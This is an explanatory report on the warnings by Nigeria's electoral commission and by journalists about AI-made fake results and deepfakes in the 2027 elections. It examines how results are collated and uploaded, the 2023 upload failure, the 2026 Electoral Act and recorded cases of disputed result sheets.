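# The warning by Nigeria's electoral commission about AI misinformation in the 2027 elections

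## The 2027 elections and how a Nigerian result is produced

Nigeria will elect a president and a National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and state assemblies and most of its governors on 6 February. The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) runs these elections under the constitution and alone may declare the results. In September 2026 INEC and a group of journalists separately warned that AI-made results, videos and voices could mislead voters. How easily a false result could pass for a real one depends on how INEC produces results and how long the public waits to see them.

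A deepfake is a video, image or voice recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Misinformation is any false information, whether or not the person sharing it believes it. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. A fabricated result here means a set of vote figures or a result sheet that does not come from the count. Someone can make one without AI, using only a blank form and a pen.

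### The commission, the calendar and the candidates

Joash Amupitan, a law professor and Senior Advocate of Nigeria (a rank held by senior barristers), has chaired INEC since October 2025. He told a visiting American assessment mission that INEC would deploy about 1.4 million temporary staff, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *INEC projects over 100m registered voters, to deploy 1.4m ad hoc staff*. That is roughly eight people for each polling unit, where people vote and officials first count the ballots.

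INEC has moved the election dates once. On 13 February 2026, *Press Release by the INEC Chairman* (Amupitan, 2026) set the presidential and National Assembly vote for 20 February 2027 and the state elections for 6 March, under the Electoral Act of 2022. Five days later, President Bola Tinubu signed the law that replaced that Act, the *Electoral Act, 2026* (Federal Republic of Nigeria, 2026). The new Act changed the statutory deadlines, and INEC moved the first vote to 16 January and the second to 6 February (Arise News, *INEC Reschedules Presidential Election To January 16, Governorship Polls To February 6*, 2026). Campaigning opened on 19 August 2026 for the January vote and on 9 September for the February vote.

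Eighteen candidates are running for president. The leading ones include Tinubu for the ruling All Progressives Congress, former vice-president Atiku Abubakar for the African Democratic Congress, and Peter Obi for the Nigeria Democratic Congress, according to *When Is the 2027 Election?* (Adeleye, 2026). Oyo State governor Seyi Makinde, Omoyele Sowore, Adewole Adebayo and Donald Duke are also running. ThisDay's *Tinubu, Atiku, Obi, 15 Others Make INEC’s Final List of Presidential Candidates* (2026) counts another 4,864 people contesting the 469 seats in the National Assembly.

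Tinubu, Atiku and Obi also led the field in 2023. Tinubu won with 36.6% of the vote, against 29% for Atiku and 25% for Obi, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Election Campaign Opens With President Facing Familiar Rivals* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of voters backed someone other than the winner. Talks on a joint opposition ticket for 2027 failed, and the vote may split similarly again.

### One result, from the voter to the declaration

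The Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre (PLAC), a non-governmental organisation in Abuja, laid out the sequence under the new law in *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026). The sequence is easiest to follow with a single imaginary polling unit in the presidential race.

An official checks each arriving voter with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a handheld device that matches the voter's fingerprint or, if that fails, their face. The device keeps a running total of the people it has accredited. A correct count cannot contain more votes than accredited voters, so if the total at the close is 412, there can be at most 412 votes.

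The presiding officer, who is in charge of the polling unit, counts the ballots there and writes the figures on Form EC8A, the paper result sheet. The officer signs it, the parties' polling agents countersign it, and the officer announces the result aloud. At this point, only the people present know the figures. In law, the sheet is the primary record of what happened at the unit.

The officer then copies the figures into the BVAS, photographs the sheet with it, and sends the image to the INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV), a public website where anyone can look up a polling unit's sheet. The accreditation data also goes to INEC. If there is no network, the device stores the encrypted result and sends it automatically once the officer reaches coverage on the road, as INEC's spokesman Adedayo Oketola explained in ThisDay's *INEC Tests BVAS, IReV in Mock Election* (2026).

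Meanwhile, the presiding officer takes the paper result under security escort to the ward collation centre, and polling agents may go along. Collation means adding up results level by level. The ward total goes on Form EC8B, the total for the local government area (an "area council" in the federal capital) on Form EC8C, and the state total on Form EC8D. A presidential result then goes to a national collation centre.

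At each of these levels, the collation officer must confirm that the number of accredited voters matches the BVAS record and that the votes match the polling unit results. If a party disputes a figure, the officer consults the original forms, the data on the BVAS device, the transmitted accreditation data and the transmitted results, as section 62(6) of the Act sets out. An officer who finds an error collates again and announces the corrected total. At the end, a returning officer declares the winner, which gives the result legal effect. INEC may still review a declaration under section 65, for instance if the returning officer made it under duress or officers ignored the collation procedure.

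INEC's figures for the number of polling units that feed this chain disagree. INEC (2021) announced a national total of 176,846 after creating 56,872 new units, and IReV still lists that number, but INEC's current official figure is 177,299. The observer group Yiaga Africa noticed the difference of 453 in November 2026. *Is INEC Really Ready for 2027 Elections?* (Iriekpen, 2026) reported this difference and also that the portal had 8,791 wards, although the trial Yiaga Africa was observing should have covered 8,838.

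INEC publishes only the polling unit result sheets, the first in the chain, on its online portal. allAfrica's *Why We Can't Upload Ward, LG Results* (2026) reports that Lawrence Bayode, INEC's technology director, was asked about the ward, local government and state forms at a Yiaga Africa meeting. He said INEC could not publish them in 2027 because it had neither built nor tested a system for doing so. Voters can therefore check a supposed polling unit sheet they receive on WhatsApp against the portal, but until INEC announces a state's result, they can check a supposed state total only by adding up thousands of sheets by hand.

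Speaking at Chatham House in London on 12 November 2026, Amupitan said that an audit of the 2023 election had traced the worst failures to the collation centres rather than the polling units, according to a statement by INEC (2026). The public cannot inspect the paperwork from those centres online.

### The checks built into the sheet

For 2027, INEC has added an electronic version of the paper form, Form eEC8A, which runs on the BVAS. The device checks the figures the officer enters against the accreditation total and against each other, and blocks the upload if they are inconsistent. According to Oketola, total votes cast may not exceed the number of accredited voters, and the party scores must add up to the total of valid votes. INEC's director of voter education, Victoria Eta-Messi, added in allAfrica's *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026) that the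 entries must also match the paper sheet. She said INEC made the change because some officials in past elections had uploaded images that were nothing like a result.

At the imaginary unit, 412 people passed accreditation and 405 of them voted. Five ballots were spoilt, leaving 400 valid votes, and the three parties on the sheet took 210, 120 and 70. The device accepts these figures, but it blocks the sheet if the officer types 430 votes cast or if the party scores add up to 410. An officer who made an honest mistake can correct it and try again.

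If a dishonest officer moves 60 votes from the second party to the first, the scores become 270, 60 and 70. They still add up to 400, and the number of votes cast is still below 412, so the result breaks none of the arithmetic rules. If the officer has written the same false figures on the paper, the electronic and paper versions also agree. Exposing the fraud would then depend on the people who heard the announcement and the agents who were asked to sign.

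Amupitan told his London audience, "The moment a result appears on IReV, citizens can trust what they see." The rules can't guarantee that, because they remove impossible results, and a result can be false without being impossible. Removing impossible results is still worthwhile, since by his own account sheets with more votes than voters reached the portal in 2023.

The rules also run only on INEC's own devices. They do not check a sheet that a forger draws up at home and posts to a messaging group, and a forger who understands them will make the sums add up. The public's main defence against such a fabricated result is the genuine image on IReV, which helps only once it has been uploaded. The new safeguard can delay that defence, because nobody can look up a sheet while the device is blocking it.

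### The 2023 upload failure and what the courts made of it

Before the presidential election of 25 February 2023, INEC assured Nigerians that polling unit results would go online in real time. *Electronic Transmission & Collation Of Results*, an INEC leaflet from that period, described a paper track and an electronic track under the 2022 Act, and stated that officials would use the transmitted result to settle any dispute that arose during collation.

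On election day, INEC failed to upload the presidential results in real time. Political parties and observers protested, and the delay became the central grievance of the election. In November 2026, Eta-Messi repeated INEC's explanation that the volume of data from a nationwide presidential vote contributed to the failure. The lawyer Inibehe Effiong, speaking at the same event, did not accept this. He said he had seen no scientific basis for the claim that a lack of testing at national scale was to blame, and he faulted INEC for taking so long to explain the failure. Neither presented technical evidence at the event, and the cause remains unresolved.

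The losing candidates went to court, and the legal outcome damaged INEC's standing as much as the upload failure had. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Election Results in Nigeria* (2026) traces the litigation. The judges reasoned that only a breach of the Electoral Act itself can void an election. The duty to upload results appeared in INEC's regulations and guidelines, while the Act of 2022 said only that the presiding officer should transfer the result in a manner that INEC prescribes. A failure to upload therefore could not, on its own, overturn the result. The Supreme Court took this line in *Oyetola v INEC* and again in Atiku's petition, holding that manual collation decides the outcome and that electronic tools play a supporting part unless the law clearly gives them a larger one.

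In January 2024, in *Lawal v Matawalle*, a case about the governorship of Zamfara State, the Supreme Court accepted data from the IReV portal to resolve disputed results from one local government area. So although IReV is not a collation system, a court may use it to check collation. PLAC complains, with some justification, that public debate usually overlooks this use.

INEC had promised real-time uploads, but it argued in court that its guidelines could not override the Act, that electronic transmission was not part of the legally recognised collation system, and that its officials' public assurances had no value as evidence. These arguments succeeded, but they stung voters who had refreshed the portal all night. To them, INEC had made a promise and then denied that it had legal force.

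Amupitan called the consequence a trust deficit, "damage so large that the Commission has not yet fully recovered from it". People who saw the official record arrive late in 2023 have a reason to believe a fabricated one that arrives early. When INEC calls a circulating sheet false, some of them will remember its earlier assurances.

### Section 60(3): compulsory upload, with an exception

The National Assembly responded to the rulings by writing the duty to upload into the Act. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a text that required transmission to IReV "in real time", without exception. The Senate voted on 4 February 2026 to keep the 2022 wording. After public protest, it met in emergency session six days later and accepted compulsory transmission with a proviso, which remained in the law that Tinubu signed.

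Section 60(3) requires the presiding officer to send the result to IReV electronically. If transmission fails "as a result of communication failure", the completed Form EC8A becomes the primary source for collation and declaration. Under section 60(6), an officer who wilfully frustrates transmission faces six months in prison, a fine of 500,000 naira, or both.

The Act does not say who may declare that communication has failed. The claim will normally start with the presiding officer, who has the duty to transmit. The lawyer Okeke points out in *The Electoral Act 2026* that the Act does not settle whether the officer's word is enough, whether INEC's technicians must confirm it, or whether a collation officer may reject an unsupported claim. The Act also does not define the failure, which could mean a missing signal, a weak one, a broken device, a human mistake, sabotage or an overloaded server.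 An overloaded server is close to INEC's own account of 2023, so it is unclear whether the exception would cover a repeat of that night.

Okeke's main objection is that a candidate who suspects an officer of inventing a failure has to prove that no failure took place, even though the Act did not require anyone at the polling unit to record what went wrong. PLAC had raised much the same point while the bill was before the two chambers. It did not object to a paper fallback as such, but it feared that officials could use it too easily. It proposed that the presiding officer record any failure when it happened, in a set form, with technical evidence attached.

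Defenders of the proviso cite the state of the country's infrastructure. *President Tinubu Signs Electoral Act 2026 Into Law* (TVC News, 2026) reports that Tinubu argued at the signing that voting in Nigeria remains largely manual and that the law has to guard it against technical glitches, hacking and weak networks. Without any fallback, a village with no signal would either lose a properly counted vote or openly breach the statute. PLAC, which preferred the House's version, conceded that judges might well have gone back to the signed paper under that text too. The case for having an exception is therefore strong, but none of the provision's defenders seems to have argued for leaving it undefined and undocumented.

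INEC can fill some of the gap with its own rules. Kwen (2026) reported that Yiaga Africa was still asking for them, including a procedure for communication failure, 25 days before the governorship election in Ekiti State. INEC has since issued its *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026). But the courts held in 2023 that a breach of INEC's rules that does not also breach the Act cannot by itself undo an election. That would apply to an officer who ignored a duty to document a failure, if the duty appeared only in the guidelines.

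The Act also sets no deadline for the upload. Okeke argues that this defeats the purpose, because the people who watched the count can no longer verify what goes online once the officer has left with the papers. This slightly overstates the problem, since agents who signed the sheet know what it said, and a party that kept its own record can compare it with the upload that evening. But they can no longer object before the officer leaves. In areas without coverage, late uploads are a normal part of the design, because the device stores results and sends them from the road. During those hours, the public has only word of mouth or whatever is circulating on their phones.

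Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act has raised the portal's legal status. Okeke holds that it overrides the Supreme Court's view of IReV as a mere viewing portal. Festus Okoye, a former INEC national commissioner, still treats that view as binding. In The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Ex-INEC officials fault 2026 Electoral Act, demand clarity on BVAS, e-transmission* (2026), he reads the Act as providing for two separate transmissions, one to IReV for the public and one to the collation system, and as defining "transmit" to include delivery by hand. The two men differ less in practice, because Okeke accepts that once an officer has invoked communication failure, the paper result prevails and anything on IReV only corroborates it. Election tribunals will have to settle their remaining differences after the vote.

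### How the system performed in November 2026

INEC tested the whole sequence on 28 November 2026 at 17,676 polling units, two in each ward, with dummy ballots and invented party names. Amupitan watched in Jos and was pleased with the fingerprint checks, which had hardly worked in similar trials before earlier state elections. INEC has also bought 57,000 more devices, which are projected to bring its stock to 232,846, and lowered the number of registered voters per device from 1,250 to 850.

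Yiaga Africa, which had observers at 300 of the units, agreed that the BVAS had mostly worked well there, with accreditation taking one or two minutes at 68% of the units. But only 36% had started by 9:30 a.m., an hour after the scheduled opening, and observers saw officers struggling to upload sheets, according to allAfrica's *Can INEC Address Gaps Exposed By Mock Election?* (2026). Some officers connected the device through their own phones. Yiaga Africa asked INEC to stop the portal from accepting results before 2:30 p.m., when voting was due to end.

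The trial involved only a tenth of the country's polling units, so it was a weak test of the data volume that INEC blames for the problems in 2023. On 16 January every unit will produce a sheet for each of three contests (president, Senate and House of Representatives). Most of these sheets, more than half a million in total, will be ready within the same few hours.

Smaller elections since 2023 have gone better. After the vote for the federal capital's area councils on 21 February 2026, INEC (2026) counted over 93% of polling unit results on the IReV portal by 2 p.m. the next day. The same rate nationwide would leave up to 12,000 polling units without a public result sheet almost a day after the vote. The 453 units that the portal did not list in November would be in addition to these, and unless INEC reconciles its records before January, there may be no place on the portal to upload their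 results.

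## What INEC and the journalists said

INEC issued its warning on 2 September 2026 in a keynote address by Amupitan, which Sani Adam, one of its national commissioners, read out at the annual conference of the Association of Communication Scholars and Professionals of Nigeria (ACSPN) in Abuja. The journalists' warning followed on 19 September. Dapo Olorunyomi, publisher of the online newspaper Premium Times, gave a lecture in memory of the investigative journalist Bagauda Kaltho, and the organisers then issued a communiqué.

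Both texts are testimony from people who know Nigerian elections well and have a stake in how the public sees them. Neither text reported new research, and some of the claims are much better supported than others.

### The address of 2 September

Eta-Messi released a statement summarising the address, and Arise News' *AI Disinformation Threatens Election Credibility, INEC Warns* gives the fullest account of it. Amupitan argued that generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) has made manipulated material cheap to produce and hard to detect. He cited documented cases of doctored political content from recent elections in West and East Africa, including footage that circulated around Nigeria's 2023 presidential election.

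Those cases show that people have doctored political material, but not that doing so has become cheaper or that the results are harder to catch. Every documented fake is one that somebody caught. The claim about cost is still the safest in the speech. The News Agency of Nigeria reported that a UNESCO official had already told a Nigerian audience that deepfakes and personalised influence campaigns were getting cheaper and easier to deploy, and anyone with a recent phone can confirm it. The address offered no evidence on whether Nigerian voters and fact-checkers fail to spot the fakes.

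Amupitan also said that such content could reach millions of social media users before anyone could verify it. The accounts of the speech include no example, view count or figure for how long a correction takes. The claim is plausible, especially for election results, because genuine result sheets take time to reach IReV.

His third claim was about microtargeting, which uses personal data to show different messages to narrow groups of people. According to the statement quoted in News Central's *INEC Warns of AI-Driven Disinformation*, this "allows conflicting messages to reach narrow segments of the electorate" who then share no common facts. For instance, a candidate could promise cattle herders new grazing routes in one advertisement and promise farmers in another to close the old ones, and neither group would see the other's advertisement.

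A candidate making contradictory promises is a different problem from deepfakes, although the address did not separate the two. Both promises could be genuine recordings of the candidate, so a deepfake detector would not flag either one. Exposing the contradiction would require a public archive of political advertisements. No account of the speech names a Nigerian campaign that has used this tactic or a platform where it happened.

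Amupitan also acknowledged in the address that the 2023 election showed technology "could become a source of public doubt when it underperformed". This is the best-supported part of the speech, though it puts the problem mildly. The failed uploads of that year are on the record, and an institution has little reason to say this about itself unless it is true. Amupitan added that legitimacy depends on explaining systems honestly when they fall short. In November, Effiong was still accusing INEC of having done so too late.

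In the rest of the speech, Amupitan outlined a five-point approach to preparing for the elections, including a team to answer falsehoods within the same news cycle. He promised that INEC would respond with better and faster information and would not restrict legitimate journalism or civic dissent. He spoke of manipulated video, audio and images, but the reports of the address contain nothing about fabricated election results.

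Some coverage dates the speech to August, almost certainly by mistake. An agency report on the Premium Times website, *AI-driven disinformation major threat to 2027 general election* (2026), is dated 3 August, and the newspaper later wrote that Amupitan had given his warning that month. But Peoples Gazette's *AI disinformation threatens credibility of 2027 elections, INEC warns* (2026) carried the News Agency of Nigeria's report of the statement on 2 September, and The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Amupitan, ARCON, VON chiefs to tackle digital threats at ACSPN conference* had announced the event for 2 and 3 September, with Amupitan as keynote speaker.

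### Which cases INEC may have meant

INEC did not identify the clips it had in mind. For Nigeria in 2023, the most likely examples are videos of foreign celebrities. Hannah Ajakaiye, who worked on a project about disinformation in that election, told the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, about a deepfake of Hollywood actors endorsing Peter Obi and another of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. She thought some of these deepfakes were meant to improve Obi's image. According to Trust Radio's *NBC, CEMESO Task Journalists on Fact-Checking Amid Deepfake Threats*, Akin Akingbulu of the media organisation CEMESO also listed fake celebrity endorsements among cases from 2023, along with cloned audio of invented conversations between politicians.

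The audio cases are harder to classify. After the 2023 vote, a recording of a phone call circulated in which Obi appeared to treat the election as a religious war. Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives* recounts that Obi denied saying this and that his camp called the recording a deepfake made by opponents. That allegation came from the side the recording damaged. INEC spoke of "footage", which fits the celebrity videos better than a phone call.

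The East African cases may include a clip about Kenya's August 2022 election. A voice that seems to belong to a leader from Niger tells President William Ruto, at a summit in Dakar, that he did not win the election. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check found that this never happened. The clip fits INEC's word "doctored", but dubbing a false voice over real footage does not require AI.

Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), writing for the human rights organisation WITNESS, describe a viral clip from Ghana's 2024 campaign in which Matthew Opoku Prempeh, a vice-presidential candidate, promised that his party's presidential candidate would not shut down small-scale mining. His campaign quickly dismissed the clip as doctored. Journalists were stunned, and one called the denial gaslighting. If the clip was genuine, this is a case of the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real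 evidence as fake when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. An electoral commission that labelled a genuine clip fake would help the person who lied about it.

INEC had plenty of material to cite. The European Commission's Capacity4dev website hosts a study with separate chapters on disinformation in Kenya's 2022, Nigeria's 2023 and Senegal's 2024 elections. If INEC had named even one clip, listeners could have judged whether AI had made it and whether it had fooled anyone.

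### The lecture of 19 September

The Africa Media Development Foundation (AMDF) held its eighth Bagauda Kaltho Media Lecture on what would have been Kaltho's birthday. Olorunyomi said the 2027 elections would be hard for journalists "because of the increasing use of artificial intelligence to produce fabricated election results". He also mentioned deepfake videos and manipulated audio. allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026), a reprint from Premium Times, includes his remarks and the communiqué. Titus Usman, publisher of Jewel Treasure Newspaper, and Sekyen Dadik, AMDF's executive director, signed the communiqué.

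Olorunyomi began with fabricated results, which the reports of INEC's address had not mentioned. Unlike a fake endorsement, which might change how someone votes, a fabricated result appears after the voting and can persuade the losing side that INEC has robbed them. It also competes directly with the official declaration, which may take days. AI would help a forger produce result sheets for hundreds of polling units, each in different handwriting.

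The phrase "increasing use" implies that people are already producing results this way and doing it more often. Premium Times quotes no example from Olorunyomi or the communiqué, and the background it adds supports a weaker claim. It mentions an unnamed report that found manipulated audio, old videos presented as new and false claims about the electoral process, but that report treated AI-made content and fake results as a potential danger. The newspaper also recalls that Reuters found fake endorsements and forged statements in 2023, some of which got into mainstream media, though it does not connect these to AI. Fabricated results and AI had both been used in Nigerian politics by September 2026, but nothing in the Premium Times article shows anyone using AI to fabricate results.

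Olorunyomi's other main claim was that falsehoods often spread faster than journalists and fact-checkers can respond. He gave no figures for this either, but it deserves some weight as testimony because he runs an organisation whose staff do this work every day.

The communiqué called for newsrooms to strengthen their verification and train staff in fact-checking and AI. It also called for closer cooperation between journalists, civil society and technology companies, and for media-literacy programmes in schools and religious organisations. Olorunyomi also complained that journalists were poorly paid and that the Cybercrimes Act, which can land reporters in court, was being used against the media. He was describing the conditions in which the press would have to catch more fakes.

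### The speakers' interests and their links

INEC has good reason to worry about fakes, because every fabricated result challenges its authority. It also has some reasons to emphasise them. It was short of money, and according to the September address, it had proposed a substantial budget with large allocations for technology and was still waiting for the full release of the funds. And if the public comes to believe that AI is the main threat to the election, INEC's own failures may look smaller.

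Amupitan also has a personal stake. INEC had earlier denied in a press statement that he had an account on X and called a partisan post attributed to him a fabrication. His warning that people can fake the words of public officials is also his own defence. This doesn't make the warning false, but INEC is a party to one of the disputes over what is genuine.

Olorunyomi publishes Premium Times, which carried the main report of his lecture. He is also chief executive of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), a non-governmental organisation that runs the fact-checking service Dubawa. He said in the lecture that verification tools needed wider access and institutional support. An organisation like CJID would be an obvious recipient of that support.

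INEC and the journalists spoke at separate events, but they had ties to each other. In mid-October both INEC and CJID took part in the AI and Democracy Forum, which Yiaga Africa organised in Abuja. Its outcome document warned that deepfakes, cloned voices and coordinated disinformation could undermine the elections, according to allAfrica's *INEC, Others Seek Safeguards Against Ai Threats to 2027 Elections* (2026). The forum's supporters included Microsoft, Google and TikTok. In November INEC warned again at a summit hosted by CJID. Institutions that share events and partners tend to share a message, so their agreement in September is weaker confirmation than if each had reached its view alone.

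### From a "triad" in March to a named website in December

Amupitan had mentioned AI well before September. On 26 March he told an audience of security chiefs and alumni of the National Institute for Security Studies that Nigeria faced "a sophisticated triad of electoral challenges", though the text of the speech, *Remarks by the Honourable Chairman, Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC)*, lists four: volatile social media, AI-driven disinformation, foreign information manipulation and poor logistics. He gave no example of AI-made material. As a remedy, he asked the security services to move from reactive policing to proactive intelligence.

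On 8 April Amupitan told the Broadcasting Organisations of Nigeria that the most dangerous weapon of 2027 would be "a smartphone-user's lies amplified by an uncritical broadcast station", not a ballot-snatcher's gun, according to Trust Radio's *Amupitan speaks on Most dangerous weapon against 2027*. Legit.ng's *INEC Announces 'Most Dangerous Weapon' Against 2027 Election* quotes a more careful version, in which the greatest threat "may no longer be physical disruptions". The reports of the speech do not mention AI. The lie he described could be a typed message that becomes harmful when a radio or television station repeats it. This time he wanted stricter editorial guidelines inside media organisations, and he reminded broadcasters of the fines and prison terms in the Electoral Act (Arise News' *Amupitan Calls For Stricter Media Guidelines To Tackle Election Misinformation* (2026)).

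He also told the broadcasters that elections are now contested in the information space as well as at the polling units. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Stakeholders chart path against misinformation, disinformation ahead of general elections* reports that Bayode, the technology director, said nearly the same thing in a keynote to a conference on misinformation, and listed algorithms, viral content and, increasingly, AI among the new battlegrounds. By September, AI had become central to the commission's message.

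INEC also had to explain why it was using AI while warning about it. In his keynote to the October forum, Amupitan said algorithms "will not and must never" decide the 2027 vote. He also described how AI could plan delivery routes for election materials, find duplicate voter records and flag suspicious figures in uploaded result sheets, and he announced that INEC had set up an AI unit (allAfrica's *Ai Won't Decide Outcome of 2027 General Election* (2026)). On 2 November he repeated that AI "is not an enemy of democracy", but said that cloning a public figure's voice or making a realistic video of an election official announcing something false no longer took expertise and money (allAfrica's *INEC Chairman Says Ai Can Strengthen Democracy, Warns Against Election Disinformation* (2026)).

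That November event was a summit in Abuja on AI and foreign interference, chaired by Attahiru Jega, who led INEC during the 2011 and 2015 elections. allAfrica's *Jega Warns Against Unchecked Use of Ai* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the benefits of AI, warned of its misuse and asked for a rapid-response framework. He also suggested that African election commissions consider chatbots that answer from officially verified data, so that citizens can check claims quickly. He understood that some commissions had already found them useful, but did not name any.

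Such a chatbot could quickly settle a rumour that a polling unit has moved. It could do much less about a fabricated state total on election night, because INEC would not yet have a verified figure.

Amupitan was more pessimistic that day than in his September address. He said public awareness "alone is no longer an adequate defence" against synthetic content, and that telling citizens deepfakes exist would not stop well-coordinated, highly funded operations aimed at specific groups. In September he had called for sustained investment in media literacy. Now he wanted a permanent structure in which authorities, fact-checkers, broadcasters and platforms would work together to verify evidence and pass on reports of incidents. He did not say who was funding these operations or identify any that had taken place in Nigeria.

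On 25 November, his spokesman Oketola said in a speech delivered for him at CJID's summit that deepfakes and synthetic voices could weaken confidence in the election, keep voters at home and set off panic or communal violence, according to allAfrica's *INEC Sets Up AI Unit to Combat Election Misinformation Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026).

The December statements were more definite about what was already happening. On 2 December, Suleiman (2026), in *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts*, reported Amupitan's warning that AI can clone voices, fabricate videos and generate documents in seconds. He said such tools, combined with coordinated posting and partisan rhetoric, are routinely used to confuse people about voting procedures. "Routinely" is a stronger word than anything in the September address, and it makes a claim about frequency that one speech cannot establish.

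A day later Florence Adenike Tadese, INEC's administrative secretary in Lagos, spoke for Amupitan at the annual lecture of the Crime Reporters Association of Nigeria. She warned of fake audio messages announcing that a polling unit had moved or that the election had been called off, deepfake videos, and unauthorised websites carrying fake election results. The speech named one website, neis.ng, which INEC accused of circulating fake results from its mock election (allAfrica's *INEC, Police Warn Against Fake News, Political Violence Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026)). INEC was now warning of fake results, the danger Olorunyomi had put first in September. But the report of the speech does not say that AI produced the figures on the website, and someone could have invented them without it.

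The national police chief, Olatunji Disu, spoke at the same event and talked mostly about threats that don't require AI. He worried about false reports of attacks on polling units, premature announcements of results, and old videos presented as current, any of which could cause a riot.

### How others received the warning

The first reply came from INEC's hosts at the September conference. ACSPN's president, Rotimi Williams Olatunji, asked INEC to make sure its equipment worked, help telecommunications companies reach rural areas and be ready to debunk fake news on social media around the clock. Another speaker, the communication scholar Uwaoma Uche, wanted INEC to remain neutral "at all cost". The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *ACSPN, dons, Ali-Balogun charge INEC on neutrality* reports both requests. The scholars accepted that fakes were a problem, but many of their requests were about equipment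 and neutrality.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI. Its entry, *INEC Warns of AI-Driven Disinformation Threat to 2027 Nigerian Elections*, classifies the warning as an "AI Hazard", meaning that harm is plausible but has not yet occurred. The label suits a forecast, but the entry is not an independent assessment of that forecast, because it is based on press coverage of INEC's speech. Nor is it an OECD endorsement, since AI wrote its summary and reasoning, and the OECD states that the monitor does not represent its official views.

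Daily Trust, an Abuja newspaper, gave the most searching response in an editorial on 30 September, which allAfrica republished as *INEC Must Brace Up for Ai Threat* (2026). It called the threat "not theoretical", citing media investigations that had found fake results and fabricated claims around the 2023 vote. Those findings show that Nigerian elections attract falsehoods, but the editorial's claim that generative AI could make the problem far more sophisticated is a prediction. Its examples, a cloned candidate and an official announcing a non-existent result, are hypothetical.

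The editorial also noted that INEC had recently urged editors to be careful with deepfakes and with privately collated election results. The two need different treatment, because a party or an observer group can add up genuine polling unit sheets and reach a correct total before INEC does. Such a total has no legal force, but an editor who treats it as a fake may discard the best available check on the official figure.

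Daily Trust mainly urged INEC not to use the warning as an excuse for poor communication or operational failure. It wrote that Nigerians should not be left believing that "whatever goes wrong in 2027 can be blamed on artificial intelligence". It asked INEC for a full assessment of the likely threats and for communication teams, nationally and in each state, that could answer a falsehood within the same news cycle. The newspaper had identified a real conflict of interest, because if uploads stall again on 16 January and fabricated results circulate in the meantime, INEC will be able to point to its own predictions about AI. The public will need the portal's technical records to find out which problem came first.

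## Recorded cases of false or disputed election results

Recent Nigerian elections have produced altered result sheets, genuine sheets that a party called fake, and a genuine sheet that social media users misread. There was also one direct accusation, in Osun State in August 2026, that a party's supporters were spreading AI-generated results. Olorunyomi warned about AI-generated results, but nobody has shown that AI made the false figures in any of these cases.

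### Anambra, November 2025: a party calls genuine sheets fake

After the governorship election in Anambra State, a coalition around the African Democratic Congress (ADC) posted photographs of result sheets on its X account and said the sheets were fakes meant to discredit the coalition. *Result sheet not fake as ADC Coalition claims* (Quadri, 2025), written for the fact-checking service Dubawa, tested this claim by comparing the photographs with the sheets on IReV.

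Anyone with a phone can make the same comparison:

1. Read the top of the circulating sheet for the local government area, the ward, and the polling unit's name and number. One of the Anambra photographs was from unit 014, Obosi Central School I, in Idemili North.
2. Open that unit's sheet on IReV, under the right election. The number matters, because Obosi Central School III is a separate unit, number 039. Someone who opened the wrong one would find different figures and might take a genuine sheet for a forgery.
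3. Compare the two images line by line: the number of accredited voters, each party's score in figures and in words, the totals, the corrections and the signatures.
4. Repeat the BVAS's sums: party scores against valid votes, and votes cast against accredited voters.

Quadri compared the photographs for four polling units, the two at Obosi Central School and one each in Aguata and Achalla III. The images were identical to the official ones in all four cases, and Dubawa rated the coalition's claim misleading. The fact-check omits the vote figures but names the units, so readers can repeat the comparison.

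Dubawa also called the results "accurate", but its comparison can't establish that. A match shows that a circulating photograph is of the sheet an official uploaded, not that the official counted the ballots correctly or wrote down what they counted. The coalition was still wrong about these four sheets. It may have posted in haste, but if it knew the sheets were genuine, it was trying to exploit the liar's dividend. The fact-check does not mention AI.

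INEC set up the portal only in 2020, according to Yiaga Africa's *Election Result Analysis Dashboard (ERAD) Report on Electronic Transmission of Results* (2023). Before that, a voter who received a suspicious result sheet had no official image online to compare it with.

### Kwali, February 2026: 1,219 votes from 213 voters

After the federal capital's area council elections of 21 February 2026, social media users claimed that the result sheet from the Kuroko Health Centre polling unit in the Kwali area council gave the All Progressives Congress (APC) 1,219 votes. The unit had 345 registered voters, and officials had accredited 213 of them, according to the INEC statement in PM Express' *INEC Reacts To False Claim of Result Manipulations* (2026).

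The claimed score is 1,006 higher than the number of people who could have voted that day and 874 higher than the number on the register, so it cannot be a true count. These differences don't show where the figure came from. An official might have written a false score, someone might have altered the photograph, or people might have misread the handwriting.

INEC said the figure of 1,219 was a misreading. The presiding officer told the commission that she had first written 122 for the APC, then noticed that her total was one vote too high. She recounted the ballots in the open and got 121, so she crossed out the last 2 and squeezed a 1 in front of it. The box would then have contained 121 followed by a crossed-out 2. INEC did not say how this became 1,219, but a crossed-out 2 could easily be mistaken for a 9 in a blurred photograph.

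A score of 121 passes the arithmetic check because it leaves 92 of the 213 accredited voters for the other parties, spoilt ballots and people who did not vote. A score of 130 could also pass, so the check alone cannot confirm 121. As further evidence, INEC pointed out that the officer had also corrected the score in words, the party agents had signed the sheet, and the ward's collation form recorded 121.

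The ward form matters most because if officials had used 1,219 on it, the APC's ward total would have been 1,098 votes too high. INEC attached the form to its statement, but the form is not on INEC's portal.

INEC added that the BVAS made the alleged manipulation "technically impossible", because the device would have rejected 1,219 at once. This fairly answers the specific allegation, but it is weaker evidence that 121 was correct, because a false score can also pass the device's checks.

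The explanation is convincing, although INEC was investigating its own official. Her account fits the odd shape of the number, and anyone can view the sheet on IReV. No one seems to have suggested that AI was involved, and a hurried correction and a poor photograph were enough to create a scandal without it.

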